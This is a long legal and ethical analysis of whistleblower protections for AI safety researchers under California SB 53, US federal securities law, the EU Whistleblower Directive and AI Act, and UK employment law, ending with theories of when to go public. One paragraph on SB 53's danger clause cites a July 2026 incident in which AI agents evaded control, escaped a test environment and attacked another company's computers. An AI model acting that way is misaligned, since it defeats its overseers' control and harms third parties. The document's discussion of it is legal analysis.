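SB 53 protects employees who warn of a danger before any harm occurs, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. The San Francisco Public Press misread the law when it reported otherwise. The definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires harm, but the ban on retaliation applies to a danger from a foreseeable risk. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the outlet that a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The statute doesn't require that proof, but her underlying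 point is fair, because an employee who has never seen a 50-death incident will find it hard to judge whether she is describing one.

It isn't clear who counts as a covered employee either. The term applies to employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, which might mean only the team that works on catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it could also include anyone who works on information security, since theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. A company has to tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice and sending an equivalent one to remote staff, or by sending each covered employee a written notice every year (FindLaw). If a researcher receives an individual notice, it's worth keeping, because it would make it hard for the company to deny that she was covered.

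The most useful remedy may be an early court order that temporarily stops the retaliation. A judge can issue one if there is reasonable cause to believe the retaliation happened, and has to consider the chilling effect on other employees. An appeal by the company doesn't suspend the order. The order could keep a researcher on the payroll during a case that takes years, which matters even more if her visa depends on the job. California offers similar orders to people who sue under section 1102.5.

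### Testing the five kinds of compromise

In California, whether a report of compromised safety work is protected depends heavily on how the work was compromised. The middle column below applies to any employee and the last column only to covered employees.

| What happened | Protected as a violation of law? | Protected as a catastrophic danger? |
|---|---|---|
| A product team relaxes the pathogen filter | If the company's safety framework requires the stricter filter, or the company still claims to use it | If the relaxed filter lets through expert-level help with a weapon |
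| The company withholds a finding | If a report required by law should have included it | If the finding shows such a danger |
| The company publishes 2% instead of 6% | Yes, if the test concerned catastrophic risk; otherwise perhaps under consumer or investor law | Only if the true rate shows such a danger |
| A team gets resources for five tests instead of fifty | If the safety framework promised fifty | Rarely, because missing tests are not evidence of a danger |
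| The company retrains a classifier to flag criticism of its owner | Rarely | No |

Large frontier developers break the law if they fail to follow their published safety frameworks. Staff can therefore report a company that promised fifty tests and ran fewer, but they have almost nothing to report if it promised only "appropriate testing". Companies that want to avoid whistleblower claims have a reason to write vague frameworks.

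The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of the danger clause. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might escape its test environment and warned the government. They consider it unclear whether current law would protect that person. The escape fits the kinds of incident listed in SB 53 well, since agents evaded control and attacked another company's computers. But the employee would also have needed grounds to foresee $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and a break-in at a company that hosts models might not have suggested either.

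### The critics and the case for limits

Early drafts of SB 53 also protected contractors, board members and corporate officers. According to the San Francisco Public Press, amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed the protection to employees in safety roles and restricted the dangers they could report. The outlet compared the amended bill with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect contractors and cover ordinary safety hazards.

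The omission of contractors is the most serious problem, although some contractors may legally count as employees. California's Labor Code generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company shows, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business. Testing an AI company's own models seems to be part of its usual business, but the rule has many exceptions. A contractor would probably have to litigate their employment status before a court considered the retaliation.

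The $10,000 penalty is also very small. A large frontier developer has at least $500 million in annual revenue, so it takes in $10,000 in at most about ten minutes. Damages are a stronger deterrent, since a senior researcher can lose several years of high pay, and California also allows a separate wrongful dismissal claim that can bring punitive damages.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the limits on who is protected. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualify, more of them may use the protection unfairly, and that companies need to protect their trade secrets. The trade secrets argument is weak because SB 53 protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, not to competitors or the press. The argument about unfair use is stronger. An Attorney General's office with little AI expertise could struggle with hundreds of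 reports about every alarming test result, and safety staff are likely to write better ones. But it would be better to help the office sort reports than to let a company fire a contractor who wrote an accurate one.

### Which companies SB 53 covers

The ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, meaning any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. The Institute for Law & AI's list from January 2026, which named OpenAI as the only large frontier developer and xAI as a smaller one, is out of date.

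This is a large amount of computing, but no longer an extraordinary one. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might average 40% of that in training. A cluster of 100,000 would reach the threshold in:

10^26 / (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The total includes later training of the same model, so a company can cross the threshold by continuing to improve a model that started below it.

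Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, which suggests that it considers itself covered. Google and Meta far exceed the revenue threshold, and Google at least has very probably exceeded the computing threshold. xAI should now count as large because SpaceX, which has revenue in the billions, bought it in February 2026. The statute adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own, and its definition of an affiliate includes a company that controls the developer (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

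### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects staff who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud on shareholders, a violation of an SEC rule, or mail, wire or bank fraud. A report to a manager is enough. The Act could protect the researcher if the 4 in 200 figure appeared in a listed company's quarterly report and she reasonably believed that it misled investors, even if a court later found the figure immaterial.

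She has to complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. If the department hasn't made a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, she can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. Her employer can't hold her to an earlier agreement to settle disputes in private arbitration. She has to prove that her report was a contributing factor in the retaliation, and the employer then has the same heavy burden as in California.

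In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a whistleblower did not have to prove that his employer acted with retaliatory intent. Trevor Murray wrote reports on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that they reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew his research, and UBS soon dismissed him. A jury found in his favour, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had not asked the jury to decide whether UBS intended to retaliate. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, a company can break the law without any ill will, for example if a manager sincerely regards a researcher as less useful because she won't adjust her results.

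Murray still didn't get his money. In February 2025, 13 years after UBS dismissed him, the appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect" the decision.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers stronger protection, but to fewer people. It provides double back pay, allows up to six years to sue in many cases, lets the employee go straight to court, and covers private companies. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers had reported suspected securities violations to senior managers at a company that owns data centres. The company fired him before he had told the SEC anything, so he had no claim under the Act.

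This can leave researchers at private companies unprotected. If a researcher reports to her manager on Monday, loses her job on Tuesday and writes to the SEC on Wednesday, neither federal Act will normally protect her. The SEC's 120-day rule for internal reports can help her only with an award. Dodd-Frank protects her only if she reports to the SEC in writing before the company retaliates. If she reports anonymously, she will also have to show that the company knew or suspected that she had sent the tip. Dodd-Frank also lacks the contributing-factor rule, so she may have to show that she would have kept her job if she had not reported.

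### What a stock market listing changes

Sarbanes-Oxley applies to companies that have registered securities with the SEC or have to file regular reports with it. That includes Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, which were all listed before 2026. For developers that have been private, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, protection begins when a registration of their shares takes effect, not when they announce a listing or file the first documents. A researcher can check whether a company is covered by searching the SEC's public database for its annual and quarterly reports.

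The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers subsidiaries whose results the parent company includes in its accounts. Gitau and colleagues recount that Congress clarified this in 2010, after the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the Act, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. The Act therefore protects Google DeepMind's American staff through Alphabet, and xAI's staff through SpaceX once SpaceX's own shares are registered. Courts have generally refused to apply it to people who work abroad, so it is little help to DeepMind's researchers in London.

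Staff of a private developer that supplies a listed company may also have a claim. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended the Act to employees of a listed company's contractors. But lower courts have read the decision narrowly. A researcher who reports that her private employer misled its own investors probably can't use the Act just because the employer sells software to Microsoft.

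A company's stock market listing matters far less to a researcher in California than to one in a state with a weak whistleblower law. Section 1102.5 protects an internal report of a federal securities violation whether or not the company is listed. A listing adds a Labor Department investigation and a guaranteed right to go to court instead of arbitration.

### Companies with federal contracts

Federal law already protects some private-sector employees who report a danger that breaks no law. Under 41 U.S.C. § 4712, a federal contractor may not punish an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes is evidence of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A similar statute covers defence contractors. The Department of Defense announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, so staff at several leading developers may have been able to use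 one of these laws.

Gitau and colleagues cite the first of these laws as a model for protecting outside evaluators. Sayidali and colleagues write that protections for private-sector workers are generally tied to specific forms of wrongdoing, which is true of most such protections but not of these laws. How much they help is still uncertain. A company could argue that a danger in its consumer chatbot is unrelated to its government work, and the laws restrict who may receive the report. A letter to a member of Congress or an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) qualifies, but one to California's Attorney General might not. The laws also have exclusions for intelligence work. A researcher whose employer has a federal contract should ask a lawyer about these laws early.

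### New York and Illinois

State whistleblower law usually depends on where the employee works, so a researcher in a company's New York office may have better protection than a colleague in San Francisco. New York's Labor Law section 740 protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" and sets no minimum number of deaths. It also covers former employees and individual contractors. Before going to a public body, the employee normally must try in good faith to tell the employer, unless the danger is imminent or she reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence.

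New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety law that takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower section of its own and relies on this older statute, according to the San Francisco Public Press. This probably helps researchers, because the older statute is broader than SB 53's whistleblower protections.

Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception to the rule that state laws protect only reports of legal violations, but Illinois is also an exception. Since January 2025, its Whistleblower Act has protected an employee who believes in good faith that an activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The hypothetical researcher who misread a log and reported a nerve-agent danger might therefore be protected in Illinois but not in California.

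### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792 in the Senate, H.R.3460 in the House) would give AI workers the same basic protection in every state. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the Senate bill in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to managers, regulators, law enforcement or any member of Congress. They could report a violation of federal law, a security failure that might let someone steal an advanced model, or a failure to deal with a danger to public safety, public health or national security.

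A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and could sue if it made no final decision within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. Employers could not require workers to waive these rights or to arbitrate the dispute. The burdens of proof would be the same as under Sarbanes-Oxley.

The bill's most disputed phrase is in its definition of an AI violation, which includes "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger". Gitau and colleagues want Congress to remove the words about responding, so that the law protects reports of the danger itself. They argue that no comparable federal statute has this requirement, that the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, and that a company could use any cosmetic measure as a defence.

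Their criticism is slightly overstated, because the bill protects a worker who "reasonably believes" that there has been a violation, so she wouldn't have to prove that the response was inadequate. The wording also has some merit, because safety teams look for dangerous abilities in every new model, and a company that finds one and blocks it has done what it should.

The wording is a bigger problem for early reports. Suppose a researcher learns on Monday morning that a model can help someone make a nerve agent, and tells her manager that afternoon. The company has had no time to respond, so if it fires her on Tuesday, it can argue that she reported a danger and not a failure to address it. She would have a stronger claim if she had waited a month to see whether the company ignored the problem, which gives researchers a harmful incentive to delay reporting.

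The bill's lack of its own deadline for complaints to the Labor Department may be just as serious. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) highlights the bill's six-year time limit, but that limit applies to lawsuits, which a worker can file only after complaining to the department. For that complaint, the bill borrows the procedure of an aviation whistleblower statute, which allows 90 days. Unless Congress adds a separate deadline, a researcher could lose her claim three months after being fired.

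Gitau and colleagues identify three other gaps in the bill. It doesn't cover violations of state law, so a breach of SB 53 would count only if it also involved a federal violation or a failure to respond to a danger. It leaves out employees of independent evaluators such as METR, who don't work for the developer. It also doesn't clearly include unvested shares in back pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, roughly half of it in equity. For an engineer out of work for two years, double back pay would be about $1.1 million without the equity and $2.2 million with it.

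The Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions has jurisdiction over the bill. Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's lead sponsor, publicised a letter from 22 groups to the committee's chairman in his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the best chance of a vote.

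In late September, Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent. A single senator can block such a request, as CBS News explains in a report on another bill, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. The Legal 500 described Grassley's bill as still pending on 5 November. At the start of December, lawmakers were still negotiating what to include in the defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If neither the bill nor the amendment has become law by then, both lapse and supporters will have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. A researcher deciding whether to report in December 2026 can't rely on either for protection.

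### Whether Congress could remove the state protections

The FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill introduced in July 2026, would set federal safety rules for the most capable models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, said it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones. It is unclear from that description whether the whistleblower sections of those laws would also be replaced.

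California's section 1102.5 and the general laws of New York and Illinois would probably survive, because they apply to all employers and don't regulate how anyone builds AI. SB 53's section 1107.1 is more vulnerable. Although it is an employment provision in the Labor Code, it applies only to frontier developers, so a company could argue that it is part of the state's frontier safety law. If it did not survive, researchers in California would lose their protection for reporting catastrophic dangers that don't involve a violation of the law.

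Even if every whistleblower section survived, preemption could weaken section 1102.5 indirectly. The researcher's report about the safety table is protected because SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk. If federal law displaced that ban, she would need another law that the table violated. An equivalent federal ban would be enough, since section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law.

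The risk had receded somewhat by December. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill to override only state AI laws less strict than the federal one. That would leave SB 53's protections in place unless Congress created stronger ones. The bill will also lapse with this Congress if it isn't enacted. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directs the Attorney General to sue over state AI laws, but it can't repeal them on its own, so SB 53 remains in force for now.

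## Protection in European Union and United Kingdom law

Suppose the company in the invented example also has offices in Paris and London, and a researcher in one of them finds 12 harmful answers in 200 where the published table has 4. American law would mostly not protect her from dismissal, so she would depend on the law of the country where she works. She starts with more protection than her colleague in San Francisco, because neither France nor Britain has at-will employment.

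### The Whistleblower Directive

The main European Union law on whistleblowing is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive. It requires member states to pass laws that meet a minimum standard, so a researcher in Paris would sue under the French law that implements it.

The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work. They include employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees, former staff, and job applicants who learned of the breach during recruitment. It also protects the whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of the report. It covers people who work under a contractor or supplier, so it should protect the staff of an outside evaluator that a developer hires to test a model. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act proposed in the US Congress would not cover these staff.

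To be protected, the researcher needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns an area of EU law the Directive covers. She is still protected if she makes a reasonable mistake, and her motives don't matter. She can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. Governments must encourage internal reporting where the company can fix the problem and there is no risk of retaliation, but it isn't a condition of protection. Going public is protected only under stricter conditions.

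Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and then three months to give feedback. National authorities work to similar deadlines, with up to six months for feedback in justified cases. To give feedback, the recipient only has to tell the researcher what it has done or plans to do, and why, so a company can meet the deadline by explaining that it will do nothing. Three months is also too long to wait if the release is on 14 April, and it is slower than the monthly updates that SB 53 requires.

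The Directive helps most with the burden of proof. A Californian employee must first show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. Under the Directive, she only has to show that she made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had "duly justified grounds". The researcher whose manager ranked her fourth in her team before her report and ninth afterwards could bring a case under the Directive without those rankings, although she would still want them to answer the company's explanation. A company that had closed the whole team would probably still win.

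The Directive also gives more protection than American law to people who take or disclose documents. A reporter isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She also isn't liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime, such as hacking. Under the Directive, Matthew Erhart, the bank auditor who copied files to a USB drive, would have had a better defence for taking the files that supported his allegations, but probably not for emailing customers' social security numbers to his mother.

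Employees can't sign these rights away, even in an agreement to take disputes to arbitration. However, unlike the SEC's award program, the Directive doesn't give whistleblowers a share of any fine.

### Article 87 and the 2026 amendments

The Directive covers breaches in listed areas of EU law, such as product safety, consumer protection and personal data. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended it to infringements of that Act. Before then, as AIWI pointed out, insiders had protection only if the problem also broke another EU law that the Directive covered. A researcher who reports a false safety table can now rely on the AI Act itself, whereas in April 2026 they might have had to argue that the table misled consumers.

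The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028 but did not change Article 87. The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) skip from Article 77 to Article 95, and a law firm's marked-up text, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the old wording intact. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* adds that the Omnibus did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots). Those duties matter most to a researcher at a leading developer.

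National law may be a bigger obstacle. A guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be late in applying the Directive to the AI Act. If a country's whistleblower statute lists the EU laws it covers and still omits the AI Act, an employer could argue that the statute doesn't protect reports of AI Act breaches. France is a safer place to report because its statute, Sapin II, covers breaches of EU law generally, as well as threats to the public interest that break no law.

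### What would breach the AI Act

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes their testing process and results, and give it to the AI Office on request. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer of such a model must also test it with state-of-the-art methods, document attempts to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

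These duties cover some kinds of compromised safety work much better than others:

| What happened | Probably a breach if | Probably not a breach if |
|---|---|---|
| A product team relaxes the pathogen filter | The remaining safeguards no longer control the risk | The company assessed the change and other safeguards are enough |
| The company withholds a finding | The technical documentation should include it and doesn't | The documentation includes it, but the company won't publish it |
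| The company publishes 2% instead of 6% | The documentation also gives 2%, or the company gives that figure to the AI Office | Only a blog post is wrong |
| A team gets resources for five tests instead of fifty | Five tests fall short of the state of the art | Five are enough, whatever the company promised the team |
| The company retrains a classifier to flag criticism of its owner | The classifier was a necessary safeguard and nothing replaced it | The company keeps the original safeguard running as well |

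A false blog post may still break EU consumer law, which the Directive covers separately.

The Directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach. This could cover the earlier example of a team that runs a test six times and reports only the lowest figure, because leaving out the other five runs defeats the purpose of documenting the tests.

The AI Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a company puts a model on the EU market, so falsifying an internal test of a model that never leaves the company probably doesn't breach it. But the Directive protects reports of breaches that are "very likely to occur", so a researcher who sees a false table going into the documentation for an upcoming model doesn't have to wait for the release to report it. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes,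 so it gives little help to a researcher who objects to military use of her work.

### The Employment Rights Act in Britain

The United Kingdom left the EU before the deadline for implementing the Directive and never adopted it. Whistleblowers in Great Britain rely on the Employment Rights Act 1996, which Parliament amended in 1998 to protect them. The protection covers employees, agency workers and many contractors who do the work personally. It generally doesn't cover job applicants, volunteers, people genuinely in business for themselves, or a reporter's relatives.

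A worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing. These include a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, damage to the environment, danger to anyone's health or safety, and the deliberate concealment of any of these. Parliament added sexual harassment in April 2026. The danger doesn't have to involve breaking the law, and the Act, unlike SB 53, sets no minimum number of deaths. Breaches of foreign law also count, so a London researcher can make a protected report that her employer has broken SB 53 or the EU's AI Act.

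In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a worker who reasonably believes his employer is breaching a legal obligation can be protected even if that obligation doesn't exist. But he still has to disclose information. "You don't take safety seriously" is probably too vague, while "my run gave 12 in 200 and the report gives 4" is specific enough.

The conditions become stricter as the information goes further from the employer:

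- **To the employer.** The basic test above is enough. A disclosure to a lawyer while seeking legal advice is also protected, with even fewer conditions.
- **To a prescribed person.** This is a body that ministers have listed for particular subjects. The worker must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the subject is one the body is listed for.
- **To anyone else.** She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must usually have told her employer or a prescribed person already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Going to that recipient must also be reasonable in the circumstances. The rules are looser for exceptionally serious wrongdoing.

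No specialist AI body has been on the list of prescribed persons, not even the AI Security Institute. The Financial Conduct Authority, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Information Commissioner are listed, but only for their own subjects. The Health and Safety Executive's entry covers some dangers that work activities pose to the public. A lawyer might stretch that to a model that helps with biological weapons, but the Executive has little experience of judging tests of such a model. Members of Parliament are listed too, but only for subjects that another listed body already covers. Ministers can add a body without a new Act, so a researcher should check the current list before reporting.

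Adding the AI Security Institute to the UK's list of prescribed persons would be an easy improvement, since researchers could then show a technical result to people able to assess it without meeting the conditions for wider disclosure. Campaigners want a larger reform, an Office of the Whistleblower that would set standards and support whistleblowers, but several private members' bills to create one have failed.

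### Dismissal and interim relief

In Britain, a dismissal is automatically unfair if the main reason for it is a protected disclosure. The employee can bring this claim from her first day in the job. An ordinary unfair dismissal claim normally requires two years' service, which will fall to six months in January 2027. Some resignations also count as dismissals.

The "main reason" test is harder for employees to meet than California's. If a tribunal found that a researcher was dismissed mainly for missed deadlines and that her report was a minor reason, she would lose this claim, although in California the report might be enough. The British test for lesser harm, such as a demotion, is easier to meet because the report only has to have materially influenced the employer.

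Employers can't avoid the rule by having an uninformed manager make the decision. In *Royal Mail Group v Jhuti* (2019), an employee told her line manager about suspected breaches of the rules on customer incentives, and he built a false case that she was performing poorly. Another manager believed it and dismissed her. The Supreme Court held that her disclosures were the real reason for the dismissal.

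UK law does not cap compensation for employees dismissed for whistleblowing. In an ordinary unfair dismissal case in 2026, the main award is limited to a year's pay or about £124,000, whichever is lower. A researcher who earned £300,000 and spent two years out of work could therefore lose most of her claim if she couldn't show that her report was the reason for her dismissal. Parliament has voted to remove this limit, and the change is due in January 2027.

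The most urgent remedy is interim relief. An employee has seven days after her dismissal to ask the tribunal to order the company to keep paying her until the case ends. She must show that she is likely to win, which tribunals interpret as having "a pretty good chance". This is difficult with a week's preparation, but a judge can quickly assess evidence such as the researcher's dated email to her manager. The deadline for the main claim has traditionally been three months. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for six, but working to three is safest unless a lawyer confirms that the longer limit applies.

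Any contract term, including one in a settlement agreement, is void to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. But if a researcher posts test results on social media without meeting the conditions for wider disclosure, the company can still enforce her non-disclosure agreement.

British law also protects the disclosure more clearly than the steps a worker takes to gather evidence. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher broke into his school's computer system to show that it was insecure, as he had warned. The Court of Appeal held that the school had disciplined him for the break-in, not the warning, so the Act didn't protect him.

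### The example in Paris and London

In this example, the test was about biological weapons, and the company has not answered the researcher's message by 3 April 2027. The model is due for release in the EU on 14 April.

In Paris, she can report to the AI Office that day. The Directive protects reports to EU bodies on the same terms as reports to national authorities. She should say that the 4 in 200 figure is in the technical documentation, or explain why she thinks it will be. If she has only seen it in the public report, she can say so and ask the Office to compare that report with the documentation. Pingen reports that the Office aims to tell whistleblowers within 14 working days whether it can handle a case, so she may not hear back before the release.

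If the company dismisses her on 10 April, she only has to show that she made the report and was dismissed for the burden of proof to shift to the company. A French court can treat the dismissal as void, which would entitle her to her job back. Her position would be nearly as good if the 200 requests had been about credit card fraud, because the duty to document test results isn't limited to catastrophic risks. If the company had accurately published the figure of 12 in 200 and released the model anyway, she might have to rely on the French rule about threats to the public interest.

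In London, the researcher's message to her manager is already a protected disclosure if she reasonably believes that the model endangers people or that the table breaks SB 53. The AI Office, the California Attorney General and the SEC are not prescribed persons in Britain, so a report to any of them has to meet the stricter conditions for wider disclosure. It helps that she has already told her employer substantially the same thing. Reporting to a public authority that can demand the test records, days before a release, also looks reasonable.

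She could lose protection if she files an SEC tip in the hope of an award. A disclosure at this stage is not protected if she makes it for personal gain. The Act disregards rewards payable under legislation, but a tribunal might decide that this means only British legislation. She should ask a lawyer before she files such a tip.

If the company dismisses her on 10 April, she must apply for interim relief by 17 April. She would have a reasonable case, since the dismissal would come a week after the deadline in her message. But with less than six months' service, she would generally have to prove the reason for her dismissal herself, unlike the researcher in Paris.

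### Which country's law applies

American companies' employment contracts often specify California or Delaware law, but this has limited effect for someone who works in Paris. The EU's Rome I Regulation lets the parties to an employment contract choose its law, but that choice can't deprive the employee of the mandatory protections of the country where she habitually works. A temporary posting doesn't change that country. A researcher from San Francisco who spends three months in the Paris office probably still habitually works in California, while one who moves to Paris permanently does not. The Regulation sets no time limit for a temporary posting, so a long one with no return date can be hard to classify.

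British tribunals consider whether the employment has a strong enough connection with Great Britain, whatever law the contract names. Someone who lives and works in London will nearly always qualify. In *Ravat v Halliburton* (2012), the Supreme Court allowed a claim by a man who alternated 28 days of work in Libya with 28 days at home in Preston, and whose employer was a British company in an American group. A researcher who belongs to a London team but works from home in Lisbon is less likely to qualify, and Portuguese law may protect her instead.

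Under EU rules, a researcher can usually sue in the country where she habitually works, even if her employer is based outside the EU. A clause she signed before the dispute can't require her to sue in California instead. Britain has similar rules.

A researcher's local rights may not protect her in a dispute with a foreign parent company. A researcher in Paris might have an employment contract with a French subsidiary and a share agreement, governed by Delaware law, with the American parent. If she gives the AI Office confidential test results, French courts should treat the disclosure as lawful. The parent could still try to sue her in the United States or cancel her shares, and an American judge might not apply the European immunity. She should show a lawyer both agreements before she reports.

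American retaliation laws seldom make up for this. In *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the Dodd-Frank Act didn't protect a compliance officer in China who had reported suspected bribery at a German company with shares listed in New York. A researcher in Europe can still send the SEC a tip and claim an award, but she will probably have to rely on European law if her employer dismisses her for reporting.

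## Speaking to the press or the public

By the time the researcher in the invented example considers calling a journalist, she has told her manager and perhaps a regulator, and the safety report still lists the figure as 4 harmful answers in 200. A news story could get the figure corrected within a day. But talking to a journalist would break her promise of confidentiality, usually leave her without protection under American law, and release information that nobody could take back. The moral question of when she may go to the press, and when she must, comes before the legal one.

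### De George's conditions

The standard answer comes from the philosopher Richard De George, who wrote about engineers who know that a product is unsafe. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his rule of thumb. An engineer is permitted to go public if:

1. the product will do "serious and considerable" harm;
2. she has told her superiors; and
3. after getting nowhere with them, she has tried every channel inside the company, including the board.

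She has a duty to go public only if two further conditions hold:

4. she has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

The reasoning behind the list is that people should prevent serious harm to others when they can. Employees also owe their employer some loyalty, so the company gets a chance to fix the problem first. The last two conditions exist because whistleblowing can end an employee's career, and it would be harsh to demand that she risk it if nobody would believe her or nothing would change.

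De George's list doesn't include regulators. If a regulator has power over the problem, it makes sense for a researcher at an AI company to go to it after the board and before the press.

### Davis's objection

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues that the standard theory of whistleblowing doesn't fit what we know about whistleblowers. He notes that they bear a far heavier burden than an ordinary duty to help others would impose, and that many reveal a wrong when there is no longer any harm to prevent. When there is harm to prevent, they usually fail to prevent it, so a duty that depends on success would almost never apply.

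His main case is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly argued against the launch the night before it took place in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people aboard. He then testified, against his employer's wishes, to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster. His testimony couldn't save the crew, so a theory about preventing harm doesn't easily explain why he ought to have given it.

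Davis bases the duty on complicity. On his theory, a person must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily, and if she believes that the organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to that wrong unless she speaks. Those beliefs must be justified and true. She doesn't have to show that speaking will prevent any harm, because the point is to stop taking part. She can meet the duty by telling a suitable representative of the public, such as an official.

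Defenders of the older view answer that Davis misread both the theory and his cases. They argue, for example, that Boisjoly's testimony could help prevent the next accident. That is a fair point about Boisjoly, but it doesn't apply to people who expose a wrong that is over and unlikely to recur.

### Two tests for the theories

In the invented example, the researcher wrote and ran the test that the company now cites as evidence of safety. If the requests were about biological weapons, De George would probably permit her to go public once she had tried every internal channel. He would rarely require her to. The document that would convince an impartial observer is a log entry that she shouldn't take home, and she has no strong evidence that a corrected table would stop anyone from making a weapon. If the requests were about credit card fraud, the harm might be too small for him even to permit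 it.

Davis would say she has a duty in both versions if the deception is serious. The company is using her work to mislead people and will continue to if she says nothing. Taking her name off the report wouldn't stop that. Reporting the deception to the California Attorney General or the EU's AI Office could fulfill her duty, so she might never need to call a journalist.

A weakness of Davis's theory is that it places no obligation on a colleague on another team who happens to see both figures. He is not implicated, yet he may be better placed to speak than she is. Still, the theory explains why her position feels different from his.

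The theories work less well when a danger is uncertain but very large. Suppose another researcher believes that a new model has a 1% chance of contributing to 10,000 deaths. That is 100 expected deaths, which would count as serious harm in any engineering case. But De George writes of harm that the product "will" do. Even if his first condition covers risks, impartial experts could disagree about whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%, so the conditions for a duty would not be met. Davis requires the researcher to believe, correctly, that the company is doing wrong. If the company has honestly reported the risk to regulators, whether it is doing wrong depends largely on the disputed probability, which may never be known.

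A researcher has a better case for going public over a false table than over a frightening estimate of risk, because she can know that the table is false. The estimate depends on her own judgement of a probability, and some of her colleagues will have judged it differently.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose 20 people at a company have seen the same evidence, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each of them has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it must come out. All 20 get it right with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one of them publishes is:

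1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

When any one member of a group can publish, the decision falls to whoever most overestimates the benefit of publishing, so the group will probably make the mistake of publishing when it shouldn't, even if no member is careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They compare it to an auction, where the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value.

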